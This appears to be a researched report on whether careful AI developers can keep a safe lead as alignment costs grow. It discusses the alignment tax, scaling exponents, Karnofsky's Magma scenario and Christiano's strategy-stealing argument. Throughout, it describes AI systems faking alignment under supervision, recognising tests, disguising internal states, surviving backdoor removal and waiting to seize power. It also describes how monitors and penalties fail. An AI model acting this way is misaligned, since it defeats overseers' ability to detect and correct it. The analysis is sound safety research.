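# Can safe AI systems stay ahead as alignment gets harder?

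## What it means for safe AI to hold a lead

An AI developer has a lead when its best system is more capable than anyone else's. People usually measure the lead by how many months the next developer will need to build something as good. It is a safe lead if the leading systems are actually safe. One hope for avoiding an AI catastrophe is that careful companies will build powerful and safe systems first, then use them to stay ahead of companies that take fewer precautions.

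In the catastrophe at issue, very capable AI systems pursue aims that nobody meant to give them, and people can no longer stop them. Alignment is the work of preventing this by getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including when they cannot check. That condition is hard to meet because a model with aims of its own could behave well for as long as someone could correct it, so good behaviour under supervision is only partial evidence of alignment.

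*Alignment Tax*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, defines the alignment tax, or safety tax, as the extra cost of making sure a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. It can include developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. If the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned version. If it were total, aligning a system would make it useless, and the only choice would be between unaligned AI and none. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example of a nearly total tax. A rule against building anything more capable than the AI of 2010 would prevent catastrophe, but too many developers would have strong reasons to ignore it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes two responses to the tax. Developers can become willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce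 it.

Technical papers often use the term more narrowly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in a model's score on general tests after safety training, which researchers can measure today. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples. The set that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more. For holding a lead, though, the extra time that safety takes matters most.

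In this report, careful developers are those that give up speed to reduce the risk of misaligned AI, and less careful developers are those that give up little or none. The distinction depends on what developers do, so a company that publishes a lot of safety research but never delays a model because of it counts as less careful.

The main reason for careful developers to stay in the lead rather than stop is that others would carry on. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, told alignment researchers that the world is only as safe as its least safe model. A careful developer in the lead can help reduce the danger from that model by using its own AI to find and patch security holes before a hostile system exploits them, to demonstrate dangers to people who doubt them, and to do alignment research. Holden Karnofsky hopes that careful developers will together have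 enough power to contain the rest. But in *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, he calls support for "successful-but-careful AI projects" highly controversial and says that people who take the risk seriously often assume it does more harm than good. One worry is that a careful company racing to stay ahead makes everyone else move faster.

### The argument that the lead shrinks

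The case against relying on a safe lead goes like this:

1. Careful developers start ahead.
2. Their safety methods work on the systems they have now.
3. More capable systems need costlier methods, or different ones.
4. Less careful rivals do not pay for them.
5. So every new generation of models costs the leader time that it does not cost its rivals, and the lead shrinks.

Step 1 is an assumption, while step 2 has some support. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has published a plan called "Bumpers" for aligning early AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work). The plan rests partly on the judgement that alignment is likely to be tractable with existing techniques. One of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that people rate highly. However, "work" has to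 mean "work well enough", and Dung and Mai point out that some jailbreaks, prompts that get round safety training, still succeed despite massive efforts to stop them.

The evidence is most mixed for step 3. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes to settle it separately for each kind of failure. It assumes that B = aN^α, where N is a measure of a model's capability, such as its size, and B is the effort needed to bring one kind of failure below a fixed rate. If the total budget grows in proportion to N, the share spent on safety shrinks when α is below 1 and grows without limit when α is above 1.

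The exponents that Canale has measured so far are mostly below 1. For defending text classifiers against adversarial attack, the exponent is 0.60, so a tenfold rise in N requires about four times the computing power. In a pilot on open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, it was close to zero for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky dispositions that the models stated when asked. However, the slopes rose towards 1 at the larger sizes, and the estimate for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was 0.89, too uncertain to classify. Canale makes no claim about frontier models. A low average exponent would not be reassuring either, because if several kinds of failure need correcting, the one whose demand for computing power grows fastest eventually dominates the total.

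It matters, too, what the leader pays in. A company's stock of chips can grow along with its models, and a method that consumes only computing power may get much more expensive without delaying anything. Months do not grow. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning adds time*, lists the precautions that he expects to take up calendar time: longer tests, a separate AI to inspect the first one, people who must approve every major step, a readiness to halt when something odd happens. He argues that an aligned project will need at least 50% more time than one cutting every corner, or two years more, whichever is less. If the corner-cutting project takes a year, that is six months. His support is mostly analogy, with space probes and secure operating systems among the examples, and he was writing before today's language models. I would still be surprised

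 if the extra time turned out to be zero.

Step 4 is a claim about incentives. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites a long literature on how competitors take more risk because the winner collects the gains while everyone bears the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that American and Chinese developers are already keeping the tax as low as they can, and cites the closure of safety teams at major laboratories. These closures are weak evidence, since a company can close a team and move its work elsewhere. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues more broadly that competitive pressure leads companies to neglect even basic, long-known safety practices.

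*AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues instead that competition to release models has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools, such as automated auditors that probe a model for deception or sabotage. RLHF fits this account well, because it makes a model more useful as well as better behaved. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) says developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it is simple to add and barely reduces capability, which accounts for both observations. So rivals will probably adopt safety measures that customers notice. Step 4 needs only the weaker claim that they will skip expensive precautions against failures no customer has yet seen.

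### Two ways to lose a safe lead

As models improve, a safety method can keep working but require more resources, or it can stop working without anyone noticing. The five steps do not distinguish between these outcomes.

When alignment takes more work, the leader can see the delay in its schedule. If it keeps doing that work, the danger is that a rival overtakes it. If an alignment method fails silently, the schedule doesn't change. With RLHF, for example, Dung and Mai describe raters who want to reward a model for true statements but can no longer assess the statements. The raters can still give ratings, and training can take no more work than before, but it now rewards whatever looks true. The company may therefore stay months ahead of everyone after losing its safe lead.

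Canale separates observed alignment, which the tests in use measure, from true alignment, which would count every failure. Undetected failures use up none of the safety budget and only widen the gap between the two. In a small demonstration of this during the pilot, Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, in models of five sizes. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples removed the backdoor. Safety training that did not target the trigger left it in place at four of the five sizes. Because the flaw was planted, the result is little evidence of how often such flaws arise by themselves, but it does show how much removing one can depend on knowing its trigger.

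Running several alignment methods at once adds little protection if they fail under the same conditions. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but Dung and Mai note that this rises to one in ten if they share the same failure conditions. Their comparison of seven alignment methods suggests that the cheap ones, including RLHF, share almost all their weaknesses. The methods that avoid those weaknesses are expensive. One is Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals. Dung and Mai doubt that private laboratories would pay for it and risk falling behind. They describe their analysis, which is theoretical, as exploratory. If it is roughly right, a leader that spends less on safety to protect its lead makes silent failure more likely.

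The key hypothesis of Anthropic's "Bumpers" plan is that if an early AGI is misaligned enough to do unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time. If so, most silent failures would become known problems, which would take time to repair but would not end the safe lead unnoticed. The hypothesis covers early systems, and it has to hold the first time a serious case arises. Reed, summarising a podcast interview, writes that when an experiment produces a weak model, developers notice and try again, whereas a bad enough alignment failure may be irreversible.

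### What the leader can do

If the leader notices that its alignment methods won't be enough for the next model, it can wait, continue with less assurance that the model is safe, or try to get its rivals to slow down as well.

A company that waits uses up its lead. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a draft strategy for a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead. By default, the company would stop scaling once its AI systems could automate both AI research and ongoing safety work, and would use most of its lead to make them trustworthy. It would keep the rest because the AI systems that then took over the work would also need a lead. A company could also wait longer, let a rival overtake it and offer the rival its safety methods, but the roadmap describes this as politically unlikely because chief executives push hard to stay in front.

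It is unclear how much time would be enough. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, allows 2 to 9 months for a leading company acting alone. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* calls for more than a year. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him.

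A company that continues keeps its lead but accepts the danger. The argument for continuing is that a rival's system may be worse, so a moderately risky model from a careful company could still lower the total risk. The roadmap accepts this argument in some situations, though it calls a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" of its own plan. A company that wants to continue can also easily deceive itself into believing that its systems are safer than its rivals'.

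If rivals slow down too, the leader can wait without losing its lead. If the leader has found a solution that is easy to adopt, it may only need to give it away. If the solution is hard to adopt, the roadmap predicts that rivals who are racing hard will decline it, which leaves regulation, an agreement between governments or, at worst, sabotage. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments reach such an agreement and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In Greenblatt's plans, action by the American government might give 1 to 3 years for safety work, and a strong international agreement about 10. His tentative estimates of the risk of an AI takeover, as *The current bottleneck is political will* reports them, fall from about 45% with a handful of safety staff in each company to about 7% with the agreement. These are one researcher's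 guesses, but it seems plausible that the risk falls in that order.

### Counting a lead in months

Formal models of the tax let each developer choose its precautions in response to the others. For a first look, bookkeeping is enough:

lead now = starting lead − time spent on safety − the follower's catch-up + time gained from using safe AI in research

The leader spends time on safety that the follower does not. The follower catches up largely by drafting, which means saving effort by being behind. It can copy the leader's outputs, adopt methods the leader has proved and read the ideas the leader publishes. For this reason, *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* recommends that a careful group keep its discoveries secret. The last term counts only the leader's advantage over the follower, because the follower also uses AI in research.

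In an example with invented numbers, the leader starts 6 months ahead, safety work delays it by 0.3 months in the first generation of models, and the last two terms are zero. If the delay per generation stays constant, the lead lasts 20 generations. If it doubles with each generation, the lead runs out during the fifth, by the end of which the delays total 9.3 months.

| Generation | Lead left at constant cost (months) | Cost if it doubles (months) | Lead left if cost doubles (months) |
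|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.8 | −3.3 |

How quickly the time needed for safety grows matters far more here than the size of the lead. If that time doubles each generation, starting 12 months ahead instead of 6 preserves the lead for only one more generation. If it grows by 10% a generation, a 6-month lead lasts until the twelfth generation. Drafting shortens how long the lead lasts even when safety continues to take little time. A follower that gains half a month per generation this way cuts it from 20 generations to seven.

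Help from safe AI also has to grow. A steady saving of 0.3 months per generation would fully offset the time spent on alignment in the first generation, but a leader whose alignment time doubles each generation would still lose its lead in the fifth. The lead lasts for long only if the saving grows about as fast as the time alignment takes.

In this account, an undetected safety failure looks like saved time. If the leader in the doubling case keeps using its second-generation methods, which take 0.6 months per generation, because its tests show nothing wrong, it finishes the fifth generation 3.3 months ahead, but its systems have been unsafe since the third.

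## Karnofsky's scenario of a careful company that is ahead

The leader in that example only had to decide how long to spend on safety. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, describes a leader with more options. A large AI company called Magma has good reason to think that it can build transformative AI within a year. Such AI could do more or less all the work people now do to advance science and technology. Magma has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar. Karnofsky calls the exercise a nearcast. It assumes that the important events happen soon, in a world much like today's, so Magma has to rely on methods that researchers can already describe.

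By default, Magma would train its systems on human feedback across many kinds of tasks. Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of the exercise, that this would produce systems that try to overpower humanity. He also assumes that Magma would struggle to detect this, since penalising the bad actions it noticed might only teach the systems to wait.

Magma therefore faces what Karnofsky calls action risk, the chance that its own system causes a catastrophe. If it holds back, it faces inaction risk, the chance that another, possibly less careful company deploys a dangerous system instead. Karnofsky compares this to a race through a minefield where one mine could endanger every racer.

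Karnofsky gives Magma a partner called IAIA, an imaginary international AI agency named after the IAEA, which inspects nuclear programs. IAIA could be anything from a private nonprofit to a body backed by a treaty. It tracks projects that might build transformative AI and tries to censure or shut down the dangerous ones. Its power is mainly informal and comes from employing respected experts whose advice governments usually follow. Karnofsky assumes that Magma and IAIA are both well-meaning and competent, and that each sees the other that way. He admits these assumptions are rosy. They make the scenario close to a best case for a careful leader, so anything that could defeat Magma should worry a real company more.

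### From a lead to a safe lead

Karnofsky divides the scenario into three phases. Phase 1 lasts until Magma has systems that are transformative and reliably aligned. Magma puts most of its effort into alignment, but it also has to protect its lead. If a less careful group stole the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it would have Magma's system without Magma's precautions. Magma can also offer competitors deals, such as sharing information, holding shares in one another, or merging. Karnofsky expects such deals to become easier once Magma is clearly ahead, since AI companies currently disagree about which of them will matter.

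Drafting is a reason for secrecy, but if Magma publishes nothing, its followers may never learn about dangers they could have avoided. Karnofsky suggests sharing safety techniques widely, showing evidence of dangerous capabilities only to parties Magma trusts, and keeping the weights secret. He concedes that many findings won't fit neatly into one of these categories, because an explanation of how to avoid misaligned AI may also help people build powerful AI.

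Phase 2 starts when Magma has powerful systems it can trust, but others could still deploy dangerous ones. Magma can use its systems to patch security holes and look for signs of misaligned AI at work. Ordinary commercial products also help, since a misaligned system would have to compete with them for money and influence. IAIA might require every system above some level of capability to do as well on alignment tests as one developed with the best known methods. Countries that refuse inspections could lose access to Magma's products.

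In phase 3, the risk of anyone in the world deploying misaligned AI has become very low. The main worries are then about what people might do, such as governments using obedient AI to seize power from others.

Karnofsky dislikes saying that phase 2 begins when Magma solves the alignment problem, because he expects a different alignment problem at each level of capability. Success with one generation gives Magma better tools for the next, but it still has to find out whether the next generation is safe.

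### The hope, and why it might fail

Karnofsky's hope for phase 2 has three parts:

1. Careful developers deploy powerful and safe systems before more dangerous actors can deploy comparable ones.
2. They build a substantial advantage for these systems. Because people see them as safe, they use them widely and put a lot of resources behind them.
3. They use the systems in research towards still more advanced ones, which maintains the combined advantage of careful developers and safe AI over dangerous developers and dangerous AI.

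Karnofsky says that Magma's safe systems, together with the people and resources behind the whole safety effort, must be at least as powerful as all the less safe systems that others might deploy. This advantage is broader than a lead in months, so a company with the best model but few chips to run it on would not have it. Several careful companies might have it together even if a careless rival briefly had the best single model. Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing argument, that a safe majority can keep its share of influence, is one reason to think such an advantage could last.

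Karnofsky lists three ways the hope could fail. First, dangerous developers might invest more and pull ahead. Second, attack might be so much easier than defence that dangerous systems do catastrophic damage even when safe systems have several times their resources. In that case Magma could keep its lead and still fail, unless somebody stopped practically every dangerous deployment. Third, as in step 3 of the argument that the lead shrinks, alignment measures that work at first might become less effective as systems advance, which would make it hard for safe systems to keep their advantage.

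Many of Magma's safety measures depend on a balance between its systems and their supervisors. A system that would seize power if it could may never try, because other AI systems are watching it and because it has met many fake opportunities in training. Karnofsky thinks Magma could train a series of stronger systems this way, each helping to supervise the next. But each generation adds a new risk that the balance fails. If that risk were 5% per generation, an invented figure, and independent each time, the chance of at least one failure in ten generations would be about 40%. He therefore hopes that some generation will be capable enough to build what he calls decisively aligned systems, which would not seek power even given the chance. Nobody knows whether that is possible, or how capable a system would need to be to do it.

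In 2023 Karnofsky gave more specific reasons why three early safety measures might weaken. One is debate, in which AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. If one system accuses another of deception, the judge has to decide which to believe. This gets harder the less the judge understands the subject, and a system may also learn which false arguments people find persuasive. Researchers have since measured how well weaker judges evaluate stronger debaters.

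Another measure is red-teaming, which means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave so that developers can train the misbehaviour away. A more advanced model may notice small signs that it is being tested and behave well only during tests. Karnofsky describes how a model could still misbehave after very thorough testing, once it realises that every opportunity it was punished for taking was part of training and that the current one is real. One possible remedy is to simulate, inside the model, situations that testers cannot produce, such as a real chance to take control. Karnofsky would be much less worried if this worked well, but it was not an established technique when he wrote.

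Training on internal states runs into a similar problem. Suppose Magma can read a model's internal computations and reward the ones that look honest. The model may become honest, or it may learn to make its computations look honest while it continues to deceive. Karnofsky expects a more advanced model to be more likely to manipulate its own internal states. Magma could instead use the method only for testing and never train on the results. A model never penalised for its internal states has little reason to disguise them, unless it is capable enough to anticipate the test. But then Magma can't train away a bad result, because this would spoil the test. It has to find out what went wrong with its methods, and a less careful rival can spend that time on its next model.

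These are arguments rather than measurements, and they leave open the level of capability at which the trouble would start. Each measure weakens when the system understands its supervisors, or its own training, better than the supervisors understand the system. All three could therefore fail together once the company's systems are capable enough, which is what Dung and Mai warn can happen with methods that share weaknesses.

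Karnofsky thinks that if AI systems rapidly become extremely powerful compared with their supervisors, the outlook is very bad almost whatever else Magma does. He also reports a reply he finds plausible, that even after a sudden breakthrough, a company could run the new algorithm on less computing power and get a system only slightly stronger than the ones it already trusts. It could then use that system to supervise a slightly stronger one. A company that is a year ahead has time for these small steps, but one whose rival has made the same breakthrough may feel that it has to use all its computing power at once.

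### If the lead is not enough

If the other measures look likely to fail in Karnofsky's scenario, IAIA might urge governments to suppress dangerous AI projects around the world by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and credible threats of military force. Magma's systems might help with surveillance or weapons. Karnofsky wants whoever approaches a government to already have good relationships there, because a clumsy warning could convince officials to deploy the most advanced AI they can before their rivals do.

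As a last resort, Magma might deploy a system with a real chance of being catastrophically misaligned if others are about to deploy something worse. Karnofsky sets a high bar for this, because a company can easily deceive itself about whether the alternative is worse.

### Why a temporary lead might be enough

Karnofsky's 2023 argument is more hopeful than the Magma scenario in one respect, because it does not require developers and governments to make many good choices. He puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the research fields and communities concerned with AI catastrophe stop growing and make no surprising discoveries.

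The argument starts with systems at roughly human level. Aligning these might be extremely hard, but it might also be easy, or happen without special effort. If it takes little effort, most developers will do it, and safe systems could greatly outnumber unsafe ones. People and safe systems might then use their numbers to win support for standards and monitoring, which would keep unsafe systems rare.

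Some of Karnofsky's optimism about human-level systems came from how companies trained models at the time. Models learned mostly by predicting text, which gave them a broad stock of human concepts. They went through very little reinforcement learning, so they had few opportunities to earn rewards by deceiving anyone. He guessed that the situation would get worse as companies used more training that rewards results. Developers now use far more reinforcement learning, which weakens this part of his case.

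He also points out that alignment research may not need to keep up with capabilities for long. Researchers could find a scalable solution, a fairly cheap method that keeps working as systems improve and that developers widely adopt. They could also produce a decisive demonstration of danger, and AI systems could help persuade governments to impose strict standards and monitoring. Or AI could become so good at finding and patching security holes that people can contain even extremely capable systems.

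This means that even a temporary lead can be enough, if it lasts until the leader's research yields a scalable solution that others adopt. In the earlier example where safety delays double, the leader falls behind during the fifth generation. If it finds such a solution in the fourth and others adopt it, the later delays never happen.

Karnofsky thinks there could be only months between human-level AI and something far more capable. Large numbers of AI researchers might get a lot done in that time, but they could also speed up work on capabilities. He suspects, without much confidence, that AI research would mainly make each system more capable rather than produce more systems at the same level. That would be more dangerous, because Magma's supervision has to keep up with the most capable systems and not just with the number of systems.

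### Why the number of developers matters

Alignment might not be enough even if it takes little extra effort. Karnofsky considers a case in which a project can make its powerful system safe with about 10% more effort. He still calls this "nerve-wracking", because so many others could try to build such systems without putting in the extra 10%.

Magma can put in 10% more effort and keep its lead. Even if the extra effort turned entirely into delay, a one-year project would take about five weeks longer, well within a six-month lead. But Magma's lead doesn't make other developers take precautions. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 90% chance of making the extra effort, independently of the others. The chance that at least one skips it is then 27% with three developers, 65% with ten, and 96% with thirty. The number of developers will probably grow over time, because building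 a system of any given capability gets cheaper and easier.

Real decisions would not be independent. A law or a convenient piece of free software could get nearly everyone to take the same precaution, while a price war could lead many to drop it. The example still shows why a low safety tax and a long lead may not ensure safety when there are many developers.

Whether one careless developer could cause a catastrophe depends on the balance between attack and defence, and Karnofsky is fairly optimistic about that balance. He argues that people who want to cause mass destruction turn up from time to time but have not managed it on the scale that some of these arguments predict. Misaligned systems might also not attempt an attack that they expected to lose. The historical evidence is limited, because the people who wanted mass destruction did not have the abilities of an advanced AI. If Karnofsky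 is right, careful developers can tolerate a few unsafe systems, but otherwise each additional developer adds another chance of disaster, however far ahead Magma is.

### A reply, and a case for letting a rival go first

The forecaster Eli Lifland and a co-author replied to Karnofsky with separate estimates of the chance that Magma avoids an AI catastrophe. Lifland estimated 25% and his co-author 56%. They also gave ranges for where their estimates might end up after a few months of full-time thought, 10% to 50% for Lifland and 42% to 78% for his co-author.

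Their estimates differ partly because they disagree about what Magma has to achieve. Lifland is more than 95% confident that it must eventually build an AI that people could trust with full control of the future. He doubts that Magma could hold off misaligned AI for more than a few years by other means. His 25% is the sum of his estimates for four routes to such an AI. The most likely route, at 10%, is a theoretical insight that nobody has foreseen. His co-author assumes it is enough for AI to do what its users intend. She puts the chance of this happening without months of special work at between 10% and 60%, and thinks that useful AI assistants would greatly improve the odds if it doesn't. The two estimates are therefore of somewhat different things, and averaging them would mean little.

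Neither Lifland nor his co-author thinks that more effort would change the odds much. Lifland guesses that losing half of the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent, would remove about 3% of the chance of success, and his co-author guesses 0.4%. Lifland's reason is that success depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody controls. If that is right, a longer lead will help only in the fairly narrow range of cases where alignment is hard enough to need the extra time but easy enough to solve with it.

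The reply also disputes one of the scenario's safeguards. Karnofsky argues that even a small increase in the chance of catching deception could make it much less rewarding, particularly if Magma gives extra-large penalties for deception that is hard to detect. Lifland and his co-author point out that Magma has to know how often it catches this deception to set the right penalty. If Magma believes it catches half of all cases, it might double the penalty to compensate, but if it really catches 5%, the expected penalty is only a tenth of what it intended. Magma could raise the penalty much further, but it will sometimes punish honest work by mistake, and a system that risks enormous penalties for honest work may stop doing anything useful.

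The pair's main addition is an agreement between leading companies to deploy whichever of their systems is most aligned. They argue that alignment depends partly on luck, so the company that spends the most on safety may bet on the wrong research and get a worse result than a company that spends less. In one of their examples, a company has a 10% chance of building a fully aligned system and its rival has a 4% chance. When the first company tests its system, it will usually find a problem and lower its estimate below 4%. It should then prefer to let its rival try.

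They also work through a toy model in which one company puts a third more resources into alignment than another. Each system's alignment varies randomly around the amount of resources put into it, and the value of the future rises with the square of alignment. The company that put in more then runs a test that halves its uncertainty about its own system. There is about a 30% chance that the result makes it prefer the other company's untested system.

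Under such an agreement, the safe lead would survive even if Magma lost its own lead, as long as the system that overtook Magma's was safer. Like the AI 2040 roadmap, Lifland and his co-author doubt that a company would readily let a rival go first. Decision-makers care about prestige, and deploying the most important technology in the world would bring a lot of it.

The proposal also relies on tests that show which of two systems is more aligned. If advanced systems recognise tests and behave well in them, the companies might choose the system that is best at hiding its aims. Such an agreement is therefore most useful early, while the tests still work.

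### What Karnofsky has said since

Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. His wife is Anthropic's president and a co-founder, so he has a large financial stake in its success. Before he took the job, he argued that careful developers should keep building AI, but his later defence of Anthropic's strategy is not disinterested.

In the July 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, from 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky says he thinks too many AI companies don't believe in the risks or are willing to accept them. He therefore rejects the idea that the companies are stuck in a coordination problem, where all of them want to slow down but none dares to go first. If Anthropic slowed down, he thinks the companies that dismiss or accept the risks would be pleased and would find it easier to recruit. If everyone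 who shares his concerns left AI development, he expects progress would slow only slightly and the overall effect would be bad.

This makes the deals in phase 1 look less promising. In his earlier minefield argument, he worried about two companies that both wanted to move slowly and raced only because of each other. An agreement could help those two, but it would do much less about a third company that wants to race. Lifland's proposal has the same weakness.

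Karnofsky now puts more emphasis on making safety measures easy to adopt. He tells 80,000 Hours that a company can get large benefits from a very small safety tax if it chooses its measures well. A company at the frontier can test such measures in practice, and competitors may then copy them. This directly addresses the problem of the missing 10%, since fewer developers will skip a precaution that places almost no burden on them. But these measures may not keep working on much more capable systems.

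Karnofsky gives roughly even odds of things going well even if the world remains reckless, and rates humanity's handling of AI so far at close to 0 out of 10. He says a few months with human-level AI could provide millions of person-years of work on safety. He argues that having 90% of resources on the side of good has usually been enough to win.

But in the same interview he describes how a misaligned system could defeat that majority. Its best strategy might be to stay helpful and honest while people put it in charge of more and more, and to act only when nobody could resist. Developers could then believe that 90% of AI systems were on their side when the true share was far lower. To rely on the majority for protection, they need a way to check that it exists other than watching how the systems behave.

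Karnofsky's views on a careful company slowing down alone are clearest in *responsible scaling policy v3*, a February 2026 post about a revision he led of Anthropic's safety policy. He thinks it is a mistake for responsible developers to slow down when others won't. He allows that a small number of companies might slow somewhat if they were far ahead of everyone else, which is roughly Magma's situation. He opposes Anthropic committing in advance to a pause that might last for years. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports Anthropic's own argument that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has abandoned commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

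The February post also weakens one of Karnofsky's own hopes from 2023, that there would be a decisive demonstration of danger. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections because it could no longer make a good case that a particular risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, after considerable work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this a "grey zone" and expects developers to stay in it for a long time. A decisive demonstration could come only after they leave it. He fears that a company pausing alone before then would seem to be crying wolf, although he can imagine a future in which pausing to raise the alarm is the best option.

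Karnofsky does not expect voluntary policies to keep the risk low, whether or not they include a promise to pause. He told 80,000 Hours that he sees no way to get the risk really low unless government policy plays an important part, so that every developer has to follow the same rules. In the Magma scenario, IAIA was responsible for bringing that about.

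## Christiano's argument that a safe majority can keep its share

Karnofsky hopes that careful developers and their safe systems, once well ahead, can stay ahead. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano gives a reason to think they could. His idea is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much. For example, if an unaligned AI can make money by trading, an aligned AI can trade in the same way and give its owners the profits.

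An unaligned AI may have a precise goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips, while people are still working out what they want. Christiano therefore requires only that people gain flexible influence, which they can decide how to use later.

The word "stealing" comes from game theory and is a little misleading, because nobody has to watch the rival and copy its moves. Christiano expects an aligned AI to search for good strategies as skilfully as an unaligned one, and so to find equally good ones. This partly answers the objection that a copied strategy always comes too late. But it also makes alignment harder to achieve, since the aligned AI has to plan as well as the unaligned one while still doing what people want.

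### Ninety-nine groups against one

Christiano argues that if people control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1%, people can hope to end up with about 99% of the influence over the future. Suppose the people split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, making 100 equal players. If every group uses a strategy as good as the AI's, all 100 players should expect the same share of the influence, 1% each, so the 99 groups together should expect 99%.

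Christiano takes this argument from Jessica Taylor, who proves a general version in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In her games, the players' shares always add up to 1. If a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, it can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total. In Christiano's example, k is 100. Each group needs only as much coordination among its own members as the rival has, and the groups don't have to coordinate with one another.

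The proof holds only under strict conditions. Two players who swap actions must also swap results, so nobody can have a built-in advantage. The total must be fixed, so nobody can destroy anything. The majority also has to know the rival's strategy. Taylor points out that knowing it might not be enough in the real world, where the best way to gain resources depends on an agent's circumstances. A strategy that suits the rival's position may have to be adapted before anyone else can use it, and she doesn't know how to do that in general.

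Smaller majorities can also end up with less than their proportional share. Suppose five players have a dollar each, and each chooses red or blue. Everyone who picks the more common colour pays a dollar, and those who picked the other colour share the money. Two of the players agree to pick different colours. The other three do best by splitting two and one, but they still lose 50 cents between them. They are 60% of the players but finish with half the money, which is all that Taylor's theorem guarantees them.

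A majority that works together can sometimes get much more than its share. Taylor describes a game in which any majority can take almost everything. Christiano likewise thinks a large coalition of people would not have to match an unaligned AI's strategies, because it could stop the AI from doing something bad.

But the argument applies only once people have a majority. In a comment on Christiano's post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah agrees that people would probably keep their 99% if they had solved alignment and were not fighting among themselves. He is less sure how they would get there. He usually worries about scenarios where developers fail to solve alignment and deploy unaligned systems anyway, and he expects those systems to end up with most of the resources. Christiano's example better fits a scenario where developers have mostly solved alignment and a few unaligned systems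 appear by accident or through malice. As Karnofsky warned, developers could believe they were in that position while many of their own systems were only waiting for an opportunity.

### Eleven ways the assumption can fail

Christiano treats the assumption as a good approximation, not as strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. The judgements in the last column of this table are not his.

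| How the assumption can fail | Christiano's view | Worse with more capable AI? |
|---|---|---|
| People can build capable AI but can't align it | The most important failure | Yes |
| Later generations want different things | Important in the past, but later generations may be wiser | Unclear |
| Institutions pursue aims of their own, such as easily measured ones | A real problem, but smaller than AI alignment | Yes, if AI runs the institutions |
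| People are fragile, and aligned AI has to keep them alive | Extreme protection is possible but almost certainly unnecessary | Yes, if attacks become easier |
| A rival manipulates the people whose wishes aligned AI follows | People could cut off contact, at a high cost | Yes |
| Some values are easier to persuade people of than others | More important than fragility, because it matters before AI is powerful | Yes |
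| A minority makes threats that the majority can't copy | Could be a big deal | Unclear |
| Reckless agents take risks that careful ones refuse | Probably minor, since deliberate destruction is easier than accidental | Depends on the technology |
| Agents with simple aims find it easier to cooperate | Probably manageable | Yes |
| Much of our influence might come through simulations of civilisations like ours | No obvious effect on the argument | Unclear |
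| People spend resources on things other than long-term influence | Mostly a one-time loss | Unclear |

The rest of the argument depends on alignment. If every sufficiently capable AI ended up trying to make paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips.

Lukas Finnveden points out in the comments that several of the other failures have a common cause. It may be easier to build AI systems and institutions that pursue goals people can easily check, and easier for agents to cooperate on simple goals. For example, it is easier to give an AI a clear training score for increasing a company's sales than for keeping people well informed and in control. The advantage of easily checked goals probably grows as AI gets better at raising whatever score its trainers use.

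People could lose much of their influence over the future by spending on other things, even if the AI never outwits them. In Christiano's example, the AI puts all its resources into influencing the future while people put in a tenth of theirs. The AI's 1% of resources then competes with 9.9%, which gives it about 9% of the influence. Christiano thinks this loss would happen only once, and that the majority might recover some of it by taxing those who save. Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, is more concerned. He argues that if people would decide on reflection that the long-run future matters more than they now think, even one loss of this size could waste much of what they care about.

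Many readers were not persuaded. In a poll attached to the post, 23 readers estimated the probability that the assumption is close enough to the truth to act on. The median estimate was 28%, and only four were above 50%. The respondents chose to take part, so the poll is weak evidence about whether the assumption is true.

### Plans that people can't check

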